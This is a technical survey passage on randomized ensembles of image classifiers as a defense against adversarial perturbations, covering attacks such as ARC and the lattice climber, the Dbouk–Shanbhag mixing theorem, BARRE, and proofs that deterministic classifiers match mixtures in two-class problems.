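| ResNet-20, SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
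| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

BAT scores 9 to 15 points higher than adversarial training under adaptive PGD, but 1.5 to 6 points lower under ARC. With a Euclidean budget of 128/255, the results under the two attacks differ less, by 4 to 15 points, but BAT again scores below the single network under ARC in all eight settings.

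The comparison is slightly unfair to BAT, because the baseline was attacked with PGD and the mixture with ARC, which is a little stronger even against one network. Under ARC, the single ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 scores 42.36%, which cuts BAT's deficit from about 5 points to 1.65. The deficits in the maximum norm shrink to 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on ImageNet.

On SVHN the order reverses, with 49.01% for the single network and 52.01% for the mixture. This gain can't be real. The mixture's second member has a robust accuracy of 0%, so an attacker can fool it on every picture. ARC fooled the first member on 50.99% of pictures. An attacker who targets the first member on those pictures and the second on the rest causes an error of at least 0.9 × 50.99% + 0.1 × 49.01% = 50.8%. The mixture's robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.2%, and ARC's estimate was almost 3 points too high.

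The same calculation shows, without any new attack, that BAT is less robust than reported. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD fools the first ResNet-20 on 54.34% of pictures and the second on all of them. Attacking one network or the other on each picture limits the mixture's accuracy to 46.5%, compared with the 61.1% measured under adaptive PGD.

The second network has hardly any robustness of its own because it trained only on pictures altered to fool the first. It does resist those pictures well, which Dbouk and Shanbhag say made the mixture falsely appear robust. When the first network had a weight of 0.8 or more, attacking it alone did more damage than any adaptive version of PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack. ARC did more damage than all of these attacks at every weight. Under ARC, the mixture was most robust when the first network had a weight of 1, so that the second was never used.

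Dbouk and Shanbhag tested adaptive PGD with averaged losses and with averaged scores and found little or no difference. Two common ways of strengthening PGD made the attack weaker. The ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random starting point and to 62.95% with ten random restarts. Restarts keep the alteration with the highest average loss, and in a mixture that alteration may fool fewer members than another with a lower loss. More PGD steps didn't close the gap to ARC either. Pinot and colleagues had relied on extra steps and restarts when they concluded that their results were sound.

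### Mixtures of other networks

Several methods train networks to have different weaknesses, which a mixture needs. DVERGE, from 2020, trains an ensemble so that attacks on one member do not carry over to the others. It was not designed for random draws, but its networks can be used that way. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three publicly available ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE and drew each with probability 1/3. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the pictures altered to fool another, but almost none of those altered to fool itself.

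At a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the DVERGE mixture scored 43.36% under adaptive PGD, close to the 45.66% of one adversarially trained network, but only 14.88% under ARC. So on average, a single alteration left about two and a half of the three members wrong, although alterations aimed at one member had rarely fooled the others. Low transfer between members is weak evidence that no alteration fools them all, because an attacker with access to every member can search for one that does. Mixtures trained with two other diversity methods, ADP and TRS, also did worse under ARC, and the drop was again large for TRS.

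Only one kind of mixture kept an advantage in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests. They adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and chose among them with equal probability. Each network alone had a robust accuracy of about 62% in the Euclidean norm. The mixture's accuracy under ARC grew with the number of networks, but the gain was below 3 points even with all eight. Adaptive PGD overstated the robustness of these mixtures only slightly, which Dbouk and Shanbhag expected because every network was robust. They recommend such mixtures as a baseline for future methods, and in 2023 they proposed their own method for training mixtures, called BARRE.

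Meunier and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, trained every member of their mixtures against attacks throughout. These members resemble the eight networks more than they resemble BAT's second network, so adaptive PGD probably overstated their robustness less than BAT's. But the reported gains were only about one to two points, smaller than ARC's error on SVHN.

### Attacks since ARC

*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025), which first appeared in 2023 as *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, calls ARC the previous state of the art but shows that it has the opposite weakness to adaptive PGD. ARC attacks one member at a time, so it can miss an alteration that fools several. The paper compares both attacks with the best possible one on two linear classifiers, varying the angle between the classifiers from 0 to 180 degrees, and finds that neither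 attack is better at every angle.

They distinguish three properties of attacks. An effective attack raises the mixture's error whenever possible, which is nearly the same as consistency. A maximal attack fools a set of members with one alteration, and no alteration could fool that whole set plus another member. An optimal attack causes the highest possible error. For linear members with two classes, ARC is effective but not maximal, and adaptive PGD is neither. Because finding an optimal attack is NP-hard, they aim for maximality.

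The lattice climber attack keeps a pool of members that it can fool together. It takes the members in order, usually from the most probable down, and tries to fool each new one along with everyone already in the pool. If it succeeds, the member joins. If not, the attack drops that member and goes back to the previous alteration. For each attempt it uses PGD to minimize the average over the pool of

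$$\max\big(y f_i(x+\delta),\,0\big),$$

the "reverse hinge loss", where fᵢ is the member's score. This is zero once member i errs, so the attack gains nothing by pushing a fooled member further. For linear members the average is convex, which means that PGD with suitable settings finds an alteration that fools the whole pool if there is one.

The table gives the probability of an error when each attack is applied to the two classifiers from before, with boundaries at distance 0.8 and a budget of 1. At 70 degrees, the bisector crosses both boundaries.

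| Angle between the directions | Best possible | Average loss | Average probability | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 degrees | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 70 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

At 70 degrees, ARC first fools f₁, then overshoots toward f₂ and moves the input back across the boundary of f₁. The lattice climber keeps f₁ in its pool while it searches, so it finds the bisector.

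The lattice climber is optimal for two members if it starts with the more probable one, but with three it can fall short. Suppose the members have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the attacker can fool either the first alone or the other two together. The attack starts with the first member and can't add either of the others, so it stops at an error of 0.4, although fooling the other two would give 0.6. Trying other orders would find the better alteration here, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and report that it is better than earlier attacks at fooling several members at once.

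They also think that the lack of strong attacks has held back research on randomized classifiers and limited their use. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, excludes classifiers that use randomness in their computation because, according to its maintainers, such defenses often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness".

New randomized ensembles are still being proposed with other kinds of tests. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) proposes training many weak classifiers on different subsets of the input's features and answering each query with a random few of them. It measures robustness on synthetic data by how many queries an attacker needs when they can see only the answers. An attacker with full access needs no such queries, so a higher count does not show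 that the adversarial risk is lower.

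## 2023: how much a mixture of given classifiers can gain

The attacks of 2022 broke particular mixtures but did not settle whether any mixture could work. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag studied how much a defender can gain by choosing at random among a given set of trained classifiers. They found the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers helps, and they derived a limit on the gain for any number of classifiers. They then used these results to design a new training method, BARRE.

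### Why the risk is made of straight pieces

The effect of an alteration at a given input depends only on which members it fools. Two members give four possibilities (neither, only f₁, only f₂, or both), and M members give at most 2^M. The mixture's error probability is the sum of the probabilities of choosing the fooled members, and the attacker picks the achievable combination with the largest sum. For example, if the attacker can fool either f₁ alone or f₂ and f₃ together, the error probability at that input is max(α₁, α₂ + α₃).

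Each sum is linear in the probabilities, so the largest of them is a convex, piecewise linear function. The adversarial risk averages these functions over all inputs, so it is convex and piecewise linear too. This holds for any classifiers, any number of classes, and any closed and bounded set of alterations, including ones that no norm describes well, such as a patch stuck on part of a picture.

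A convex function made of straight pieces reaches its lowest value at a corner, where pieces meet, or at an end of its domain, so the defender only needs to check a finite list of probabilities.

### The condition for two classifiers

With two members, every input falls into one of five cases. Let α be the probability of drawing f₁.

| What the attacker can do at the input | Share of inputs | Error probability |
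|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but never both with one alteration | p₁ | max(α, 1−α) |
| Fool both with one alteration | p₂ | 1 |
| Fool only f₁ | p₃ | α |
| Fool only f₂ | p₄ | 1−α |
| Fool neither | p₅ | 0 |

The inputs in the top row are small games of matching pennies, since the attacker has to guess which member will answer. The mixture's risk is

$$R(\alpha)=p_1\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+p_2+p_3\,\alpha+p_4(1-\alpha).$$

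Used alone, f₁ has risk R₁ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and f₂ has risk R₂ = p₁ + p₂ + p₄, so R₁ − R₂ = p₃ − p₄.

As α increases, the risk changes at the rate p₃ − p₄ − p₁ while α is below 1/2, and at the rate p₃ − p₄ + p₁ once it is above. If p₁ is larger than the gap between p₃ and p₄, the risk falls until α = 1/2 and then rises. Otherwise it never changes direction, and the defender does best by always using the better member. Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem is that mixing beats both members if and only if

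$$p_1>|R_1-R_2|,$$

in which case the best choice is a fair coin, with the risk

$$R(1/2)=\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2-p_1).$$

Suppose f₁ has risk 0.5 and f₂ has risk 0.6. If 30% of inputs are matching-pennies inputs, choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin lowers the risk to 0.40. If only 8% are, the fair coin's risk is 0.51, so the defender should use f₁ alone.

If mixing two classifiers helps at all, equal weights are best, even when one classifier is better than the other. Putting more than half the weight on either one adds more risk on the matching-pennies inputs, where the attacker aims at the likelier classifier, than it removes elsewhere. Vorobeychik and Li found in 2014 that equal probabilities were also best in their game, although their attacker was trying to copy the classifier.

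With three members, the list has ten candidates. The defender may use one member, toss a fair coin between two, draw all three equally, or draw one member half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Uneven weights can be best when two members share weaknesses. Suppose that on half the inputs the attacker can fool either f₁ alone or f₂ and f₃ together. On the other half, f₁ is safe and the attacker can fool f₂ or f₃ but not both. Drawing f₁ half the time and the others a quarter of the time each gives a risk of 0.375, while every other candidate has a risk of at least 0.5.

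### Lower and upper limits

The matching-pennies inputs are a subset of those where f₁ is vulnerable and of those where f₂ is, so p₁ can't exceed the smaller risk. Putting this into the theorem gives a limit for any mixture of two:

$$R(\alpha)\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\tfrac12\max(R_1,R_2),\ \min(R_1,R_2)\Big\}.$$

If two classifiers have adversarial risks of 0.5 and 0.6, no mixture of them can have a risk below 0.3. If one classifier's risk is more than twice the other's, no mixture does better than the lower-risk classifier alone.

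For M members, number them from the lowest risk, R₁, to the highest, R_M. The limit is then

$$R(\alpha)\ \ge\ \min_{k}\ \frac{R_k}{k}.$$

The proof uses the best case for the defender, in which no alteration fools more than one member and the members are vulnerable at the same inputs as far as their risks allow. If the defender chooses among the k best members with equal probability, the attacker can succeed on a share R_k of inputs, where R_k is the kth lowest risk, but only against one member in k. The mixture's risk is therefore R_k/k. With risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, this is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Even in the best case, the third member adds nothing unless its risk is below 0.9.

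For every list of members' risks, Dbouk and Shanbhag construct an example that reaches the limit, so no tighter limit can be proved from those risks alone. Real networks may fall far short of the limit.

A mixture is never worse than its worst member, but a voting ensemble that adds up scores can be. Suppose there are two inputs, both positive. One classifier gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of −3, and the other classifier does the reverse. Each is wrong on one input, so a mixture of them is wrong half the time. The scores add up to −2 on both inputs, so the ensemble is always wrong, even without an attacker.

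### A ceiling on BAT

Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that BAT's second network has a risk of 1, which limits how accurate BAT can be under attack. Suppose the first network's robust accuracy is 0.42, as Pinot and colleagues reported for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the weights are their 0.8 and 0.2.

On 42% of inputs the first network is safe, so the attacker fools the second, and the mixture is right with probability 0.8. On the other 58% the attacker can fool the first network, which leaves the mixture right with probability 0.2 at most. The mixture's robust accuracy is therefore at most

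$$0.42\times0.8+0.58\times0.2=0.452.$$

Pinot and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 0.55. Their mixture contained a more robust version of the first network, which scored 0.46 alone, but this raises the ceiling only to 0.476. Since attacks can only overstate robust accuracy, both ceilings are if anything too high. The ceiling is highest when the two networks have equal weights, and even then it is 0.50, below the reported figure.

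Under the theorem, apart from ties, the best choice is either to pick between the two networks with equal probability or to use one of them alone. But Pinot and colleagues' search gave weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and when Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the search for smaller networks in 2022, weights of about 0.9 and 0.1 did best against adaptive PGD. The true risk can't have a clear minimum at such weights, so the apparent optimum must come from errors in the attack.

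Dbouk and Shanbhag also argue that BAT fails a necessary condition for any gain. If every member except the first has a risk of 1, the lower limit is the smaller of R₁ and 1/M, so the number of members, M, must be at least 1/R₁. But with R₁ = 0.58 the minimum is 1.7, so BAT's two members meet the condition. Two would be too few only if R₁ were below 0.5.

A BAT mixture that chooses between its two networks with a fair coin could therefore beat the first network alone. By the theorem, this would require matching-pennies inputs to make up more than 42% of all inputs, which is more than 72% of those on which the first network is vulnerable. In the 2022 tests with ARC, which attacks one member at a time, the BAT mixture was most robust when it never used the second network.

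### Beating every base classifier

The two-classifier theorem compares a mixture only with its own members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the condition for beating every classifier in the base set H, for mixtures of any size, including infinite ones such as a network with random noise added to its weights. Their central quantity is the matching penny gap of an input,

$$\pi(x,y)=\Pr(\text{the drawn member is vulnerable})-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Pr(\delta\text{ fools the drawn member}).$$

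A member is vulnerable here if some alteration within the budget fools it. The gap is zero if one alteration fools all the vulnerable members at once. If the attacker can fool each of three equally likely members, but at most two of them with the same alteration, the gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

They prove that a mixture's risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap over all inputs. The mixture therefore has a lower risk than every classifier in H if and only if

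$$\mathbb{E}[\pi]\;>\;\sum_i\alpha_i R(f_i)\;-\;\inf_{f\in H}R(f).$$

The right side is how much the members' risk exceeds that of the best available classifier, on average, and the gap has to be larger than this. If H contains only two classifiers, each drawn with probability 1/2, the gap averages p₁/2 and the right side is half the difference between their risks, so this reduces to Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition.

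A larger H makes the test harder to pass. In the earlier example, mixing classifiers with risks of 0.5 and 0.6 gave a risk of 0.40. If H also contains a third classifier with a risk of 0.35, the average gap is still 0.15, but the average risk of the two mixed classifiers now exceeds the lowest risk in H by 0.20 instead of 0.05, so the mixture does worse than the third classifier.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a small example in which a mixture of two linear classifiers beats every single linear classifier. Half of all inputs are positive and lie at one point in the plane, while the other half are negative and split equally among three other points. Every linear classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/3, and two reach exactly that. Choosing between those two with a fair coin gives a risk of 1/4. They also prove that, because there are only two classes, some nonlinear deterministic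 classifier does at least as well as the mixture.

The gap can be as large as 1. In the paper's extreme example, there is one input, and H contains every classifier with a straight boundary exactly ε away from it, in all directions. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers, so each has a risk of 1. But doing so requires moving the input the full distance ε straight towards that classifier's boundary, which fools none of the others. A mixture that picks a classifier uniformly at random therefore has a risk of 0.

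In two dimensions, raising the budget by 1% lets one alteration fool every classifier whose direction is within about 8 degrees of the alteration's, which increases the mixture's risk from 0 to about 4.5%. A classifier that always gives this input's label would have a risk of 0, but it isn't in H.

Mixing classifiers never helps when their boundaries are parallel, like contour lines around a single region. Any alteration that crosses the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one, so the attacker never has to choose which classifier to fool, and the gap is zero. The cutoffs on a line in the bell-curve example are parallel in this sense, so randomizing gained nothing there against an attacker who could alter inputs without penalty.

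### Attacks that transfer between members

Both conditions depend on inputs where members are vulnerable to different alterations. Dbouk and Shanbhag write that such inputs are hard to produce in large numbers because alterations transfer, meaning that an alteration made for one network also fools another. Every input where that happens belongs in the second row of the table, where the mixture is always wrong, instead of the top row, where randomizing helps.

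Suppose two classifiers in a mixture are vulnerable on the same half of all inputs, so each alone has a risk of 0.5. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the risk to 0.25 if no alteration fools both. If some alteration fools both on half of the vulnerable inputs, the risk is 0.375. If that happens on nine tenths of them, the risk is 0.475, only 2.5 percentage points lower than with either classifier alone.

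Several training methods try to reduce transfer by making networks differ. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), GAL pushes the networks' gradients apart, and EMPIR stores some networks at very low numerical precision. Stronger attacks later broke both. Another method, TRS, is based on the theory that the networks must be smooth and have different gradients.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues think that such training should increase the matching penny gap, and they leave designing algorithms that maximize the gap directly to future work. A larger gap helps little, however, if the training also makes each member weaker. The members of the DVERGE mixture, for example, resisted attacks aimed at each other but almost none aimed at themselves, and the mixture did badly under ARC.

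### BARRE

The formula for the fair coin's risk, (R₁ + R₂ − p₁)/2, gives the defender two aims: keep each member's own risk low and make p₁ large. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed their Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles (BARRE) to pursue both. It trains the networks one after another:

1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next network as a copy of the previous one, add it to the mixture and give all members equal probabilities.
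3. For each batch of pictures, attack the current mixture, including the new network, and update only the new network on the altered pictures.
4. Every ten passes through the training data, recompute the probabilities that minimize the mixture's risk on the training pictures.
5. Return to step 2 until the mixture has enough members.

Unlike in BAT, the new network is itself among the targets, so it has to resist attacks too.

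For up to three members, step 4 checks the short list of candidates. For larger mixtures, it reweights the members with a method much like the oracle algorithm of Meunier and colleagues. This method provably reaches the best probabilities on the training pictures if the attack is perfect, but the guarantee improves very slowly with the number of rounds. With five members and the ten rounds that BARRE uses, the bound is too loose to be useful, since it allows a risk about 0.85 above the best possible even with the most favorable step size.

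Training against ARC, the stronger attack, unexpectedly produced a mixture that was much less robust on the test pictures, though it was more accurate on unaltered pictures and more robust on the training pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that ARC's alterations don't generalize, and they trained BARRE with the version of adaptive PGD that averages the members' probabilities.

They compared BARRE with one adversarially trained network and with two other mixtures. One mixes networks adversarially trained separately, each from different random starting weights. The other mixes networks from MRBoost, a method Zhang and colleagues designed for voting ensembles. The mixtures have five members, or four for ResNet-18. The table shows robust accuracy at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, measured with a version of ARC that goes through the members in random order.

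| Network and dataset | One network | Separately trained, mixed | MRBoost networks, mixed | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
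| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

BARRE beats a single network by 2.8 to 5.4 points. Mixing separately trained networks, with no effort to make them different, gives more than half of that gain in every row, and BARRE adds the remaining 0.2 to 1.8 points.

The measured gain also depends on the attack. The BARRE mixture of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 54.52% under adaptive PGD on the averaged loss, 53.62% under the original ARC and 52.13% under ARC with the members in random order. Randomizing the order lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with a total gain of 3.4 points. ARC can miss an alteration that fools several members at once, so a better attack might reduce the gain further.

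The two-classifier theorem lets us estimate how often an attacker needs different alterations to fool each member of a BARRE mixture. Solving the fair-coin formula for p₁ gives p₁ = R₁ + R₂ − 2R(1/2), and Dbouk and Shanbhag report all three risks for mixtures of two classifiers on CIFAR-10.

| Network | First member | Second member | Mixture | Implied p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 41.18% | 44.38% | 5.6% |
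| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 44.56% | 48.32% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 46.48% | 50.51% | 5.8% |

These figures are approximate because each risk was measured with an imperfect attack. For ResNet-20, the attacker could fool the first network on 58% of pictures, but had to choose which of the two networks to fool on only about 6%. On the rest of the 58%, either one alteration fooled both networks or the second network was safe. If the two networks had been vulnerable to different alterations wherever possible, the lower limit on risk would have allowed a robust accuracy of 70.6% instead of 44.4%.

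Each added member raises robust accuracy by less. The ResNet-18 mixture on CIFAR-10 gained 1.8 points from the second member, 1.1 from the third and 0.6 from the fourth. The later members were also weaker on their own. The fifth ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of 37.01%, five points below the first. With MRBoost's MobileNetV1 networks, the decline was so steep that the best mixture on CIFAR-10 gave the fifth network a probability of zero.

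### What the savings in computation are worth

Dbouk and Shanbhag present BARRE mainly as a way to save computation. The table compares a four-member BARRE ensemble with a four-member MRBoost voting ensemble on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image.

| Network | Defense | Unaltered | Under ARC | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | One network | 73.18% | 41.99% | 81 million |
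| ResNet-20 | MRBoost, voting | 76.96% | 46.34% | 324 million |
| ResNet-20 | BARRE | 75.95% | 46.44% | 81 million |
| MobileNetV1 | One network | 79.01% | 46.22% | 312 million |
| MobileNetV1 | MRBoost, voting | 80.14% | 49.36% | 1.2 billion |
| MobileNetV1 | BARRE | 79.54% | 49.38% | 312 million |
| ResNet-18 | One network | 80.96% | 48.7% | 1.1 billion |
| ResNet-18 | MRBoost, voting | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4.4 billion |
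| ResNet-18 | BARRE | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1.1 billion |

The mixture matches the voting ensemble's robust accuracy with a quarter of the operations, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. It still requires training and storing all four networks.

A voting ensemble is a weak baseline, though. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a single larger network with adversarial training can match an MRBoost ensemble in both robustness and computation, so it is better to compare BARRE with one larger network. On CIFAR-10, the five-member ResNet-20 mixture has a robust accuracy of 47.35%, compared with 46.22% for a single MobileNetV1 that takes almost four times as many operations. On CIFAR-100, the MobileNetV1 has the higher robust accuracy, 23.45% against 21.11%, and it is more accurate on unaltered images in both datasets.

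### The best deterministic networks

Much larger deterministic networks have since reached robust accuracies far above all of these figures. RobustBench, the public ranking of defenses, tests them with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the leading entry is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks this network first. For CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader is a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 42.66% robust accuracy.

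| Dataset | Best BARRE mixture | Best deterministic network on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.13% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.53% | 42.66% |

The differences of about 22 and 15 points don't show that mixing is a bad idea, because the deterministic leaders are far larger than BARRE's small networks and were tested with different attacks. The leaders also trained on extra synthetic images, 300 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100, while BARRE used only the standard datasets. RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers, so a mixture of large networks could not appear in the ranking even if it did better.

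A standard attack can overstate the robustness of deterministic defenses too. MeanSparse, second on the CIFAR-10 list, adds an operation to the leading network and has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operation.

A defender could in principle train two networks as robust as the CIFAR-10 leader and choose between them at random with equal probability. Each would have a risk of about 0.26, so the theorem would allow the mixture a risk as low as 0.13. But if an attacker needed different alterations to fool the two networks on only a tenth of the pictures where they were vulnerable, about the rate in BARRE's ResNet-20 mixture, randomizing would add 1.3 points of robust accuracy and require twice the training.

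## Two-class problems: some deterministic classifier always does as well

The gains in the last section came from comparing a mixture with its own members or with other classifiers of the same kind. With two classes, those gains disappear if the defender may use any deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that for every randomized two-class classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher. The theorem assumes that the attacker can alter inputs within the budget without penalty. The proof shows how to build the deterministic classifier from the randomized one.

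### Drawing a threshold at random

Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "positive" to input x. The threshold classifier h_t answers "positive" if h(x) is at least t, and "negative" otherwise. If a defender draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses h_t, the answer is "positive" with probability h(x), because that is the chance that t is at most h(x). Every randomized two-class classifier therefore behaves like a random choice among its own threshold classifiers.

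Take a negative input, and let S be the highest value of h that the attacker can reach within the budget. The randomized classifier then errs with probability S. The attacker can fool h_t for every t below S and for no t above it, which is a share S of the threshold classifiers. For a positive input, let I be the lowest value of h within reach. The randomized classifier errs with probability 1−I, and the attacker can fool h_t for every t above I, which is a share 1−I. The two numbers agree at every input, so averaging over inputs gives

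$$R(h)=\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt\;\ge\;\inf_t R(h_t).$$

R(h) is the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, so at least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than R(h). Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state this equality for an h that is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers mixtures and most kinds of noise. For other cases they state an inequality, which is enough for the same conclusion.

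Randomizing does not help here because the threshold classifiers are nested, meaning that the region h_t labels positive can only shrink as t rises. For a negative input, the alteration that raises h the most fools every threshold classifier that the attacker could fool. As with parallel boundaries, the attacker never has to choose which classifier to fool, so the game is not matching pennies.

The argument works only for two classes, where a single number describes everything the randomized classifier might answer to an input.

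### The line example solved

In Meunier and colleagues' line example, a fair coin chooses between f₁, which answers "positive" only on the far left, and f₂, which answers "positive" only on the far right. The mixture's risk is 3/4. It answers "positive" with probability 1/2 in both outer regions and 0 in between, so thresholding this probability gives only two classifiers.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Adversarial risk |
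|---|---|---|
| "Positive" if either member answers "positive" (t up to 1/2) | 0 | 1 |
| "Positive" only if both do (t above 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair-coin mixture | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The two members never both answer "positive", so the "both" rule always answers "negative". It misses every positive input, but no attack can increase its risk. Each rule corresponds to half of the thresholds, and the two rules' risks average 3/4, as the theorem requires.

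If a biased coin picks f₁ with probability 0.7, thresholding gives three classifiers. Thresholds up to 0.3 give the "either" rule, those between 0.3 and 0.7 give f₁ alone, and higher ones give the "both" rule. Weighting each classifier's risk by the length of its threshold range gives an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85, which equals the risk of the mixture.

No classifier, deterministic or randomized, has a risk below 1/2 in this example, because the attacker can move every positive input to 0, where the negative inputs already are. Any answer at 0 is then wrong half the time. That attack and the classifier that always answers "negative" form a pure equilibrium.

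A classifier that never answers "positive" beats the mixture under attack, but it errs twice as often on unaltered inputs. If the defender can tolerate an error of at most 1/4 on unaltered inputs, a deterministic classifier has to answer "negative" at 0 and "positive" at −1 or +1. The attacker can make any such classifier wrong on every input, so its risk is 1, compared with 3/4 for the mixture. Randomizing can therefore help even with two classes if the defender has a separate limit on ordinary errors. If the defender instead minimizes a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, the theorem's conclusion holds, because both errors are averages over the same thresholds.

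### Votes that replace mixtures

For a mixture, h(x) is the total probability of the members that output "positive", so each threshold classifier is a weighted vote. With M equally likely members, there are M different votes, from "at least one member outputs positive" to "all of them do". With unequal probabilities, there can be up to 2^M votes.

The theorem guarantees that some vote does as well as the mixture, but not that the majority vote does. With three members, the "at least one" rule predicts positive if any member does. It is wrong on a positive input only if the same alteration fools all three members, but on a negative input fooling one is enough. The "all three" rule has the opposite bias. Which vote is best depends on how common each class is and where the members are weak. A badly chosen combination can do worse than the mixture, and Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that adding up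 the members' scores can do worse than every member alone.

A well-chosen vote can also do much better than the mixture. In the four-point example from the last section, every linear classifier has a risk of at least 1/3, and choosing between two of them with a fair coin reduces the risk to 1/4. Both classifiers are safe at the positive point. At each of two negative points, one is safe and the other is wrong. At the third negative point, the attacker can fool either one but not both. The rule "positive only if both output positive" is therefore right at every point whatever the attacker does, so its risk is 0. The rule "positive if either outputs positive" is wrong at all three negative points and has a risk of 1/2.

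In general, let R₁ and R₂ be the risks of two classifiers, and let p₁ be the share of matching-pennies inputs. The theorem and the fair-coin formula of Dbouk and Shanbhag together give

$$R(\text{either})+R(\text{both})=R_1+R_2-p_1.$$

In the earlier example, with risks of 0.5 and 0.6 and p₁ = 0.3, the risks of the two votes add up to 0.8, so at least one vote has a risk no higher than 0.4, the risk of the fair coin. Training networks to have different weaknesses therefore helps a deterministic defender at least as much as one who randomizes.

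The "both" rule in the four-point example labels a wedge between two straight lines as positive, which no linear classifier can do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that mixing gains nothing if the set of base classifiers also contains the "either" and "both" rules for every pair of its members. Cutoffs on a line have this property, since "above 0 or above 0.5" is the same as "above 0". Networks of a fixed size generally lack it, because the "both" rule requires two networks side by side.

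### A pure equilibrium with any deterministic classifier

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) reaches a closely related result by studying the game between defender and attacker. The defender may label any region of the input space positive. The attacker chooses a new distribution of inputs for each class, moving no input by more than ε. This game has a pure equilibrium if inputs are lists of numbers, as photographs are.

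The duality gap is zero when the defender doesn't randomize, so no mixture of classifiers can do better than deterministic ones. For more general input spaces, in which every two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog prove that the gap is still zero, but they prove only that approximate equilibria exist.

They also give a formula for the lowest possible risk. If the classes are equally common, it is

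$$\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon),$$

where D_ε comes from pairing positive inputs with negative ones. It is the smallest share of pairs that must lie more than 2ε apart, however cleverly one pairs them. If a pair lies within 2ε, the attacker can move both inputs to their midpoint, and any deterministic classifier then gets one of them wrong.

In the line example, every positive input has a negative partner within reach, so D_ε is 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2. In the bell-curve example from 2020, with a budget of 0.5, D_ε is 0.383 and the lowest risk is 30.9%, which the classifier with its boundary at 0 achieves.

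The proof for lists of numbers uses a property of enlarged regions. Let A^ε be the region A together with everything within ε of it, and let μ be the distribution of one class. Then

$$\mu\big((A\cup B)^\varepsilon\big)+\mu\big((A\cap B)^\varepsilon\big)\le\mu(A^\varepsilon)+\mu(B^\varepsilon).$$

If two classifiers label the regions A and B positive, the "either" rule labels the union of A and B positive, and the "both" rule labels their intersection positive. Applying the inequality to both classes shows that the risks of these two rules add up to at most the sum of the original classifiers' risks. The difference between the two sums is p₁.

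Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also conclude that the best deterministic classifiers share their weaknesses. If two of them were vulnerable to different alterations on more than a negligible fraction of inputs, choosing between them with a fair coin would give a lower risk than either one alone, which the threshold theorem rules out.

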